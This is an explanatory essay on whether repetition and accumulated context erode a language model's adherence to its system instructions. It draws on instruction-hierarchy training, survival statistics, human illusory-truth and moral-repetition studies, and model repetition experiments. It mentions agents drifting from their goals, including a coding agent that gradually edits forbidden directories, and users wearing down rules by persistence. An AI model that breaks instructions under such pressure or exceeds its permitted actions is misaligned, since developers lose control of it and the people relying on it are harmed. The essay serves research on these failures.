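# Does repeated exposure within the context window wear down a language model's commitment to its instructions?

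## What would it mean for repetition to wear down an instruction?

A language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given the text so far, then draws one, adds it and repeats. Companies that build products on these models give them standing instructions, such as to discuss only cooking or never to touch the files in a certain folder. The instructions usually appear at the beginning of a conversation, and the companies expect the model to follow them until the end. By then the conversation may be hundreds of pages long, and parts of it may push the model to break the instructions, such as a request the user keeps making or a claim that keeps coming back.

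People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before (the illusory truth effect), and they sometimes grant a large request more readily after a small one (the foot-in-the-door technique). The claim that repetition also wears down a model can't be tested until "wears down" is defined, because a model has only the text and doesn't take something away from each hearing as a person does.

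### What carries over from one turn to the next

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that models work on tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of one. The context window is all the text a model can take into account when it produces its next words, up to a maximum number of tokens. The model uses its weights, numbers adjusted in training, to turn that context into probabilities for the next token. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation.

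What a user types in the fifth message does not change the model itself. It matters at the fiftieth message only if its text is still in the window, where the program processes it again. ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction, in which a summary replaces a history that has nearly filled the window. If an instruction is lost in either way, the model may well stop following it, but the cause is deletion. An instruction is worn down only if it is still in the context, word for word, and has less effect than it had.

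The text in the window is divided into messages, each with a role. User messages come from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs the model has called, such as a web search. The system prompt ranks above these and contains instructions that a developer places at the start and intends to apply throughout. (OpenAI splits this top layer into two roles, "system" for itself and "developer" for its customers.) The application assigns the roles, and the model cannot change them. Developers can also insert assistant messages that the model never wrote, and experimenters rely heavily on this.

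*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual ranking for conflicting instructions as system above user above tool, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) places the conversation history between user and tool. OpenAI is stricter about history. It gives assistant and tool messages no authority and says the model should not let its own earlier messages affect how it interprets higher-level rules. If a model followed this ranking perfectly, repetition by a user could never outweigh the system prompt, because a hundred user messages have the same rank as one.

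The ranking is a learned tendency, though, and developers typically teach it through dedicated training, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes. In the method from *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a second model rewrites half of the user prompts so that they conflict with the system prompt. The model in training is rewarded for putting the system prompt first while still helping with whatever does not conflict. This training makes obedience more likely but does not guarantee it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rules as a target that its production models do not yet fully meet.

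A model can be right to stop following an instruction. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so a user who asks for formal prose and then for slang should get slang. Even hints in the context may override some low-ranking defaults. The question here concerns instructions that still apply.

### Commitment as a probability

Because a model draws its words from probabilities, whether it follows an instruction is a matter of degree. Commitment, in what follows, means the probability that the model follows its instruction when someone tests it at a given point. The test itself, a fixed question or task, is the probe. With *s* for the system prompt, *c* for the text that has accumulated since and *x* for the probe, commitment is

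P(model follows *s* | *s*, *c*, *x*)

and wearing down means that this number falls as *c* grows. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, set up the same before-and-after comparison for a model's opinions: the distribution of answers to a question with an empty context, against the distribution for the same question after the context has filled.

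Suppose the instruction forbids quoting prices. An experimenter asks for a price in 200 fresh conversations, and the model declines in 196 of them, so its commitment, measured as the share of requests it declines, is 0.98. The experimenter then runs another 200 fresh conversations with forty exchanges inserted between the instruction and the question. The model now declines in 170, which lowers its commitment to 0.85, and the drop of 0.13 is what needs explaining.

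This definition of commitment covers only a model's behavior. Geng and colleagues point out that a model's statements and actions need not match its internal representations, and they record both its answers and the tools it picks. Under this definition, a model that recites its rule and then breaks it has low commitment.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect. A person who is asked the same question twice remembers the first time, but an experimenter can save a model's context, add the probe to a copy, and sample a hundred replies without changing the original conversation.

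### Five influences that grow together

A long conversation differs from a short one in many ways. If a model is less committed to its instructions at message 100 than at message 1, there are at least five possible causes. Separating them requires matched controls, which are runs identical to the test run except for the one factor being studied.

| Influence | What accumulates | Matched control |
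|---|---|---|
| Length | Text of any kind between the instruction and the probe | The same probe after a shorter stretch of the same neutral text |
| Repeated claims | Copies of one statement | Equally long text with no repeats |
| Pressure | Turns in which the user objects or insists | As many turns of the same length, with neutral follow-up questions |
| The model's own concessions | Earlier replies in which it gave way | The same user messages, with replies that kept to the instruction |
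| Examples of a behaviour | Instances of the behaviour, whoever produced them | As many exchanges in the same format, showing a different behaviour |

Each of these controls is harder to build than it looks. The length control has to account for dilution, in which a fixed instruction loses influence simply because more text follows it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) isolates length by replacing a stretch of the conversation with one user message that repeats a single token until the lengths match. That works for the paper's purpose, but it would be a poor control in a study of repetition, because the filler is itself extremely repetitive, even though it repeats no claim. Varied prose on an unrelated subject would work better.

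Comparing twenty copies of a claim spread through a text with a single copy at the top mixes repetition with recency, because the last of the twenty comes just before the probe and the single copy is far from it. Researchers can avoid this by putting the single copy where the last of the twenty would be and filling the rest with non-repetitive text.

Pressure often comes with reasons. A user who objects five times may offer five new arguments, and a model that changes its answer to a factual question after a good argument has done nothing wrong. Giving way looks most like wear when the user only repeats "no, you're mistaken", because the fifth objection adds nothing to the first. Instructions from the system prompt are a different case, since a good argument from a user does not give the user more authority.

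Concessions and examples are the hardest to separate, because every concession is also an example of giving way. One way to try is to present the same replies either as the model's own messages or as a quoted transcript of another assistant. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) give a model a different agent's history and let it continue from there. In another design, they use the model's own history of pursuing the opposite goal, then change the system prompt. Arike and colleagues keep the user's messages but replace everything the agent did with a sentence of random strings. These replies contain no concessions or arguments. If the model then produces nonsense too, but doesn't after equally long filler, the most likely cause is the pattern itself.

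The scoring method also matters. Both groups study drift, a gradual departure of behaviour from what the instruction specifies, in a simulated stock-trading job. Arike and colleagues measure the share of its budget that the agent invests according to its goal, then subtract the share in the test run from the share in a baseline run, so 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test gives a drift of 0.2. They set negative differences to zero before averaging. But two runs under identical conditions will differ a little by chance, so removing the negative differences pushes the average above zero even if nothing has drifted. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence of drift.

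### Repeated attempts and a rising rate

Before any of the five influences comes into play, there is plain arithmetic. Take a model that breaks a certain rule 2% of the time, independently on each request. The chance that it keeps the rule through 20 requests is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 0.67. The chance of at least one break is therefore

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

By the 35th request, the chance that the model has broken the rule at least once has passed one half, even though the model is exactly as likely to break it on the 35th request as on the first. Each request gives the user another chance without wearing down the instruction, so a user who keeps asking will probably succeed eventually and feel that persistence paid off.

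In survival analysis, the statistics of time until failure, the hazard is the chance of failing at the next step after getting this far. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) works through the case where an agent's hazard is constant. Success then decays exponentially with the length of the task, so doubling the length squares the chance of completing it. Ord recommends the constant rate as a baseline from which to measure departures, and it can serve as the baseline here too. Because total failures grow with exposure even at a constant rate, repetition wears down an instruction only if the failure rate per request rises.

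Detecting wear requires the break rate at each position in the conversation, because a rising rate and a constant rate can produce the same share of conversations with at least one break. Suppose a model's break rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points with every request, reaching 5.8% on the twentieth. The chance of at least one break in 20 requests is then about 55%, the same as for a model with a constant rate of 3.9%.

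### How the survivors mislead

The obvious next move is to compute that rate directly, by taking all the conversations that have held so far and counting what fraction break at the next request. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) defines the hazard this way for models under adversarial questioning, as the risk of a first wrong answer at a given round among conversations with none so far. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same quantity for the moment at which an agent ends its episode, with the regression

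logit *h*ᵢ(*t*) = αₜ + **X**ᵢᵀ**β**

where *h*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s hazard at step *t*, logit is the logarithm of the odds, αₜ is a baseline that can differ at every step, and **X** holds the experimental conditions, with **β** their effects. If αₜ climbed from step to step, that would look like the very thing to search for.

Differences between conversations make it hard to tell whether repetition wears down an instruction. Some requests are near the edge of what the rule covers, and some phrasings are better at getting the model to break it. Those conversations fail early and drop out of the count. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, describe how the highest-risk members of a group of people, animals or machines tend to die or fail first, so the group's failure pattern can look quite unlike that of any individual in it. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios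 and their causal interpretation*, give an imaginary example from medicine. Half the patients carry an unknown gene and die at a constant rate of 0.5 per unit of time, while the other half die at a constant rate of 0.1. The death rate for the whole group starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1, although no patient's own risk has changed.

The same mechanism can hide a rise. Suppose half of 1,000 conversations are easily moved and half are resistant. In the easily moved half, the chance of a break is 30% on the first request and rises by one percentage point with each further request. In the resistant half, it starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 points each time. On the first request, 15.5% of all conversations break. By the tenth, only about 436 are left, 12 of them from the easily moved half, and 3.8% of those 436 break. A plot of the average over surviving conversations would appear to show the model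 growing firmer with repetition, even though the chance of a break rises in every conversation.

Tests of agents face the same problem when they plot success against task length. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that such a curve can be compatible with a hazard that rises within every task, even when the curve suggests a falling hazard. Repeating each task helps show whether the hazard rises within tasks. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed, but if it rises within a task, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed. This comparison assumes, among other things, that repeated runs of a task are independent and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Horizon data never include the same task at two lengths, so Zhao calls for experiments that do.

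That experiment can be run on conversations. The experimenter takes one conversation, cuts it off at several points and probes a copy at each cut many times. Every conversation stays in the sample at every length. But once the model breaks the rule, the violation becomes part of the text, and later probes also measure its effect. Scripting the model's replies in advance avoids this, but the model then continues from words it might never have produced. Both designs have flaws, so it helps to have results from both.

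### Why it matters for agents

Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model outputs a request for an action, such as running a piece of code. The application carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues until it signals that it has finished. Such a run can last for hours without anyone reading along. Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may modify only certain files, follows this limit at first, and gradually starts modifying files in forbidden directories.

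Suppose an agent breaks a rule once in 10,000 actions on average and takes 1,000 actions in a run. If the rate is constant, the chance of at least one break in the run is about 9.5%, and a developer could correctly estimate this from the 1% chance in a 100-action test. Restarting the agent with a fresh context every 100 actions would not reduce the risk, because the hundredth action is no riskier than the first. The developer would have to lower the rate itself or check every action. If the rate rises as text accumulates, the short test underestimates the risk of the full run, and restarting becomes one of the better safeguards available, provided each new context includes the full instruction.

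One case can also turn into the other. An agent may first break an instruction by chance, with a constant probability of failure. But that break stays in the context as a concession and an example, and if either influences the agent, the next break is no longer independent of the first.

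## What does hearing a claim again do to people's belief in it?

Of the five influences, repeated claims have the longest history of research in people. Psychologists have studied them since 1977 by asking participants to rate the truth of statements they have encountered before and of comparable new ones, which serve as a control. The difference between the two average ratings is the size of the illusory truth effect.

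### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino ran the first study of whether repeating a claim makes people believe it more. As Hassan and Barber (2021) describe it in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, participants rated how true plausible but obscure statements were in three sessions. Some statements were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and others were false, such as that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). In the second and third sessions, half the statements came from earlier sessions and half were new. Ratings of the repeated statements rose each time, by as much for the false ones as for the true ones.

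Most later experiments have one exposure phase, a delay and one test. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) used this design on Americans who mostly accept climate science. In the first experiment, each participant saw 16 claims, one at a time, for eight seconds each. Four fitted the views of climate scientists, four fitted the views of climate sceptics, and eight were filler about the weather. For the next 15 minutes, participants read a passage about bread and did visual puzzles. Then they rated 32 claims, half of which they had seen before, on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

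Some claims are more believable than others, and if those happened to be the repeated ones, the result would not show whether repetition increases belief. Jiang and colleagues therefore counterbalanced the claims by making two versions of the experiment, so that the claims one group saw twice were new to the other group. A claim's plausibility then raises the averages for repeated and new claims equally and doesn't affect the difference between them.

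Participants who accepted climate science rated new sceptical claims about 2.9 out of 6 on average. They rated sceptical claims they had seen once before 0.48 points higher, and new claims from their own side 0.70 points higher. The effect of seeing a claim once before was therefore about two thirds as large as the effect of the claim matching their existing beliefs. A second experiment with more participants found similar differences of 0.63 and 0.85 points.

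### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. There were more effect sizes than studies because many studies measured the effect under several conditions. The pooled estimate was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings (their standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. Dividing by the spread lets researchers combine studies that used different rating scales. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.37 means that a randomly picked rating of a repeated statement is higher than a randomly picked rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. Repetition therefore increases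 belief slightly, and whether people accept a claim depends mostly on other factors.

The figure of 0.37 is already corrected, because the published results seem to overstate the effect. Results from small studies vary widely by chance, and if researchers published all of them, they would fall about evenly on both sides of the average. Ye and colleagues found that small studies with weak or negative results were scarce. They estimated how the reported effect grows as studies get less precise, and used that to calculate the effect expected from a perfectly precise study.

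*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) had already noted the same problem. Of the 129 studies that reported an overall test, 124 (96%) found the effect. Without selective publication, the average study would need a 96% chance of detecting a real effect to produce that rate, but estimates for psychology in general are below 50%. Journals commit to publishing registered reports before anyone knows the results, and only 44% of those in psychology have found the predicted result.

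The 96% may be a little less suspicious than it looks, because each participant rates many statements of both kinds, which makes these experiments sensitive. Jiang and colleagues calculated that 54 participants are enough for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation. But they took that effect size from an earlier meta-analysis of the same literature, so any bias in the literature also affects their calculation.

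Henderson and colleagues planned a meta-analysis but dropped it after a trial run on papers from that earlier meta-analysis. Those papers often left out figures needed to compute an effect, such as how much the ratings varied. When Henderson's team then mapped the whole literature, they found that 49% of the studies reported no usable measure of this variation. Ye and colleagues did run a meta-analysis, estimating 136 missing standard deviations from the studies that reported them. Their pooled effect ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on the values they filled in. They also warn that their correction for missing small studies is less accurate when results vary this much between studies. It seems safe to say that the effect exists and is modest, but these estimates are not precise to the second decimal place.

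Ye and colleagues found a larger effect for ordinary statements, mainly trivia (0.41), than for news headlines (0.17). One reason may be that researchers choose trivia that nobody is sure about, whereas many of the headlines came from misinformation studies, which did not select for ambiguity. Readers may also be more careful with anything that looks like a social media post. Whatever the reason, the figure for headlines is probably the better guide to claims that people have some reason to doubt.

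The effect of repetition did not differ reliably between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). It was 0.36 for exact repeats and 0.63 for repeats that kept only the meaning, but the difference was not statistically significant and the second figure rests on just 16 effect sizes. The effect did not clearly fade with time, and was still 0.25 in tests more than a week after exposure. What people do at first exposure matters more. Judging a claim's truth then, or seeing a sign that it is false, weakens the effect, while general warnings made no clear difference.

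Knowing that a claim is false gives people only limited protection against the effect of repetition. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which repetition raised belief that the leopard is the fastest land animal, even among people who knew it wasn't. The evidence on extremely implausible claims is mixed. Ye and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably increase belief in them, while Hassan and Barber cite a study in which it did. If nearly everyone rates a statement "definitely false" both times, a small increase in belief might not show on the rating scale.

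### What further repetitions add

Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed a statement several times before the test, so their estimate describes the effect of one earlier encounter. Henderson and colleagues found that 85% of studies also showed each statement only once in the exposure phase. The few experiments that repeated statements more times are more useful for asking whether repetition wears down a model's commitment to its instructions.

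Hassan and Barber showed 51 participants trivia statements in random order, with each statement appearing one, three, five, seven or nine times. Participants rated how interesting each one was at that moment, which kept them reading without asking them about truth. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.76, statements shown once 4.27, and statements shown nine times 4.69. In a second experiment, with 57 participants, statements appeared up to 27 times.

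| Showings a week earlier | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating (1 to 6) | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.62 points. The next eight together added 0.52, and the eighteen after that added 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Participants also saw every statement at the test, so the largest gain came from the second encounter.

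Hassan and Barber describe this curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of encounters adds the same amount. A logarithm did fit the ratings better than a straight line in both experiments, but the ratings flatten faster than a logarithm would. Counting the test as an encounter, the rise from 10 encounters to 28 was about a seventh of the rise from one to two, whereas a logarithm predicts about one and a half times that rise. Hassan and Barber also note that ratings seem to level off after nine showings. They compared the logarithm only with a straight line, so a curve with a ceiling remains possible. The difference matters for extrapolation, because a logarithm keeps rising slowly, while with a ceiling the thousandth repetition would add nothing.

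Participants also had no stake in the trivia they read on a screen for about an hour, and Hassan and Barber suspect that wandering attention made the effect larger. A more lifelike experiment found a flatter curve. In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) sent false headlines to people's phones for 15 days and then asked them to rate how true the headlines were, from 0 to 100. The ratings again rose quickly and then levelled off. On the fitted curve, headlines seen 16 times, including once at the test, were rated about 4 points higher than new ones.

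### When repetition looks like persuasion

Hassan and Barber summarise an experiment in which Koch and Zerback repeated a claim that, unlike an item in a list of trivia, had an easily seen motive behind it. Participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The statement that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared either one, three, five or seven times in the interview.

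The repetition had two opposing effects. It made the statement more believable, as usual. But readers who read it more often also trusted the speaker less and were more inclined to see an attempt to persuade them, and so rated the statement as less true. Psychologists call this resistance to pressure reactance. The second effect obscured the first in the overall ratings, and Koch and Zerback separated them with a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates several links between measurements at once. The result therefore depends on the model having the right links, and it comes from a single statement in a single article.

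Repetition in a story can increase belief instead of provoking resistance. Hassan and Barber also describe work by DiFonzo and colleagues, who repeated rumours up to nine times within a narrative and still saw belief rise, by less each time. In advertising research, one meta-analysis found that attitudes towards an advertisement improve for about ten exposures and then decline. Whether repetition makes people believe something more or less can evidently depend on why they think the speaker is repeating it.

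### Why a repeated claim seems truer

The most common explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person processes something. A sentence is easier to read the second time. People have learned that statements they process easily tend to be true, so they take the ease as evidence, without noticing that it came from the repetition. In support, Hassan and Barber cite experiments without repetition, in which people rated statements as truer when the typeface was easy to read or the speaker was easy to understand.

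According to the referential account, each repetition of a statement strengthens the connections in memory between its concepts, such as giraffes, pregnancy and 425 days. The statement feels doubtful when these connections are weak, and starts to feel like part of what the person knows as they strengthen. This account is compatible with fluency, since well-connected concepts are also easier to process. Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a possible result of the stronger connections.

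On both accounts, the effect is a kind of mistake. In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) use a formal model to argue instead that believing repeated claims is a sensible habit when most sources are honest but sometimes get things wrong.

A calculation much cruder than their model illustrates the idea. Suppose a source checks a claim afresh each time and gets it right 80% of the time. A listener who starts at 50% should be 80% confident after hearing the claim once, 94% after hearing it twice and 98% after three times. If the source is right only 30% of the time, the listener should drop to 30% and then to about 16%. So repetition should raise belief, by less each time, when the source is usually right, and lower belief when the source is usually wrong.

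The rational account is weakest where it assumes that each repetition reflects a fresh check of the claim. Someone who reads the same sentence aloud twice provides no more evidence than someone who reads it once, and in the laboratory the experimenter simply chooses which sentences to repeat. A defender of the account has to say that people bring a useful habit into a setting where it doesn't apply. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to distinguish from the fluency explanation, in which people also rely on a normally useful cue that misleads them in the laboratory.

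All three accounts allow for shrinking gains, so the shape of the curve is not evidence for one over the others. Similar results for exact and reworded repeats do not help much either. Ye and colleagues point out that these results fit both the referential account, which is about meaning, and a version of the fluency account in which the idea, rather than the letters, gets easier to process. A better test of the referential account would repeat the same concepts in combinations that contradict one another. The words would become familiar but the connections between the concepts would conflict, so if the account is right, belief in the statement should not rise.

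*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports an experiment with 4,947 participants that tested the rational account by varying the quality of the source. Repetition increased belief substantially less when most of the statements were false than when most were true. In the mostly false condition, a majority of participants showed no effect, and some believed statements less after repetition.

The dedicated experiment is better evidence on this point than the analysis by Ye and colleagues, which seems to contradict it. They found no relation between the share of true statements in a study and the size of the effect, but their estimate is very imprecise. Its confidence interval includes differences between all-true and all-false studies of more than a third of a standard deviation in either direction, which is about as large as the whole effect. Participants in a typical trivia study also have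 little chance of finding out how many of the statements are false.

This still does not refute the fluency explanation. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which people learned to associate ease of reading with falsehood, after which repetition made statements seem less true. People in a mostly false environment could be learning the same association, or they could be reasoning about repeated testimony. An experimenter could test this by making some new statements easier to read in a setting where most claims are false. People who have learned to distrust ease should distrust the easier statements more, whereas a clearer typeface should make no difference to people who are reasoning about testimony.

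### Familiarity and liking

The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem truer, is easy to confuse with the mere exposure effect, in which familiarity makes people rate things more favourably. The mere exposure effect applies even to things that cannot be true or false, such as an unfamiliar shape or a meaningless word. Either effect can occur without the other, as when a person comes to like a slogan they don't believe, or to believe bad news without liking it any better.

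Researchers often use fluency to explain why repetition increases both liking and belief, but the two may change differently as exposures add up. According to a meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite, liking increases up to about 62 exposures and then declines. Nobody knows whether belief would also decline eventually, because Hassan and Barber stopped at 27. The rating question should specify liking or belief, because a general opinion of a repeated statement could reflect either.

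### Repeated wrongdoing

Almost all of this research measures belief, which is different from commitment to an instruction. Participants rate how true a statement is, and no one has given them a rule to follow, so a rise of half a point on a truth scale is weak evidence about whether repetition would make them disobey one. The closest experiments are on moral standards, in which people judge an act they already consider wrong after reading about it several times.

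*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants. Participants read descriptions of wrongdoing, including business misconduct and everyday offences, and later rated those acts together with new ones. They judged the acts they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment than the new ones.

Pillai and colleagues tested this outside the laboratory. They sent 607 Americans five headlines a day by phone for 15 days. The headlines included eight false ones about corporate wrongdoing, such as one about a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On the sixteenth day, participants rated these eight and eight new ones, and this brought the number of times they had seen each old one to two, four, eight or 16. The experimenters rotated the headlines across participants, as in the standard design.

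Participants rated new wrongdoings at 80.85 out of 100 for unethicality and repeated ones at 79.40. This drop was very small, about half the size found in laboratory studies with similar material. More views lowered the ratings further, but by less each time. Ratings were about 2 points lower after 16 views than after one, as estimated from the fitted curve. Participants still condemned the acts strongly.

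They also rated the repeated headlines as truer, by almost 4 points. It is odd that they judged the acts less harshly while believing the headlines more, since one might expect an outrage that seems more real to attract harsher judgement. The main reason seems to be that participants felt less angry about wrongdoings they had read about before, and people who felt less angry judged less severely. Participants also found the repeated acts slightly less unusual, which accounted for a smaller part of the drop in severity. These are statistical associations between ratings that people gave in the same survey, so they can't prove that anger was the cause. Effron has stronger evidence, because he changed the basis of the judgement directly. When he told participants to rely on reason instead of emotion, repetition no longer made their judgements milder.

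Repetition can also make an act look worse. If many news outlets report the same scandal, readers may conclude that it is notorious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this with 3,939 participants, who read about corporate wrongdoing from several sources. Repetition still made judgements milder in some of the experiments. In the last one, the researchers told participants that each repeated wrongdoing had drawn over a million negative reactions. Participants still felt less strongly about these cases, but they no longer judged them more leniently. As with Koch and Zerback's newspaper readers, what people inferred from the repetition worked against its simpler effect.

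*True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing a stereotype once before made applying it seem slightly less wrong, even to people who had just read why judging individuals by stereotypes is harmful. The study used flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that Italians are family-oriented. One group of participants rated how true the stereotypes were, and repeated ones scored 65.6 out of 100, against 63.2 for new ones. Another group read the explanation of harm, then rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new person. Repeated ones scored 42.1 for wrongness, against 44.2 for new ones. A softer judgement of an act could come simply from believing different things about it, but that explanation seems less likely here because participants were judging something they might do themselves.

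The experiments closest to behaviour are about sharing fake news. According to PsyPost's *Repeatedly seeing fake news headlines reduces ethical disapproval towards them* (2020), Effron and Raj found that people consider it less unethical to share a fake article they have seen several times. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) confirmed the drop in condemnation with a larger and newer set of headlines. It was a registered report, so selective publication is unlikely to explain the result.

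In three of four experiments, Effron and Raj's participants were also more likely to like and share the repeated articles, even though the experimenters had told them the articles were false. Repetition could therefore affect what participants would do with a headline even if they didn't believe it. But nobody had told them not to share the articles, and most people's objection to sharing a fake headline probably restrains them less than a direct order would. To test this directly, researchers could explicitly tell people not to share such articles, show them the same ones repeatedly, and compare how often they broke the rule at the first and twentieth showings.

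## Do language models believe a claim more when it is repeated?

Researchers can give language models the same task they give people in illusory truth experiments. A model's belief here means only the rating or answer it produces. The model still has every earlier copy of the claim in its context, whereas a person has at most a memory of the first encounter.

### The human experiment on an early model

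Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, used the design of the human studies to test text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. They wrote 100 new statements, for example that the Philippines has a three-chamber legislature, and collected ratings from 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of the model with its own selection of statements.

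Each participant rated 32 statements and then another 32, half of them repeated from the first round. They rated each statement's truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from sad to cheerful) on a scale from 1 to 6. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the researchers copied its first-round ratings into the second request. For example, the second request included the model's earlier rating of a statement about frogs as quite uninteresting.

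Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment help distinguish the illusory truth effect from the mere exposure effect, which should raise those ratings too. For a statement in the middle of the scale, earlier exposure raised the truth rating by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in the model. It did not raise the other three ratings in people or the model. The model's figure is less certain (the confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.95), so the study does not show that the model was more susceptible than people.

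The rise disappeared in both groups when the first round had also asked about truth. Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis of human studies similarly found a weaker effect when people judged a claim's truth at first exposure. The model's result may have a simpler explanation, because its first truth rating was in the context and copying it would leave the average unchanged.

The model was also much less accurate than people on some of the statements. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, while people gave it 2.0. Results from a model like this may not apply to later ones.

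### One post in five feeds

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) used the same 100 statements to test four newer models: Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. All four are small, and the first three have roughly 4, 7 and 8 billion weights.

The researchers told each model to act as a social media user who could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. The model saw five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared as a post in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same context, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

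The team made ten versions of this procedure for every statement, each with different surrounding posts, and ran each version three times for each of the four qualities. They ran the three open models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next token, and GPT-5-nano at one. This produced 336,000 ratings.

For each model and quality, they fitted the line

*r′* = *r* + offset + (*r* − 4) × tilt

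where *r* is a statement's average rating when it was new and *r′* is its average after five appearances. The offset is the change for a statement at the midpoint of the scale, and the tilt describes how the change depends on the starting point. For Gemma's truth ratings at the higher temperature, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt −0.365. A statement that Gemma rated 2 when new would therefore get

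2 + 0.868 + (2 − 4) × (−0.365) ≈ 3.6

after repetition, while one that started at 6 would get only about 6.1. Repetition brought doubtful statements close to neutral and hardly changed those the model already rated as true. The end of the scale does not explain this, since the estimates barely changed when the researchers left out statements that started above 6. Griffin and colleagues had found a negative tilt for truth in both people and text-davinci-003.

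A second analysis estimated the average change for each model and quality, allowing for differences between statements and between feeds.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

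The changes in GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings were not statistically significant. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, and that Qwen shows a mere exposure effect, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other three ratings fell, which fits neither effect.

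The difference between Gemma and Qwen seems small. Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose by more than half a point, and Qwen's truth ratings rose at least as much as Gemma's. The distinction matters for explaining the effect, but both models pose the same problem for someone worried about false claims.

GPT-5-nano provides the clearest evidence that the effect is not universal. Geng and colleagues found large changes in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion, but a discussion contains arguments as well as repetition, so repetition alone may not explain the changes.

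The experiment compares five appearances with none, so it can't show whether five appearances have more effect than one. In people, the first repetition adds the most. The models also reacted to the posts, and their reactions stayed in the context. A model that has reshared a post five times and then rates it as true may be continuing its own earlier behaviour. Replacing the models' reactions with scripted replies that ignore every post would rule out this explanation.

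The ratings also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the three runs of each version were nearly identical, even at the higher temperature. The surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statement itself. Repetition, the quality rated and the choice of model together accounted for 6.4%. A test with a single set of surrounding posts could therefore easily give a misleading answer.

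### Repetition against a credible source

When a model must choose between two sources that disagree, repetition can compete with factors that should matter more. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Because the subjects were fictional and the values about equally plausible, the model could not rely on what it had learned in training.

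The researchers measured the probability of each answer, first without sources and then with a source named for each table. If naming a government agency as the source of an answer raises that answer's probability from 50% to 60%, the model's preference for that source is 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first. Most of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

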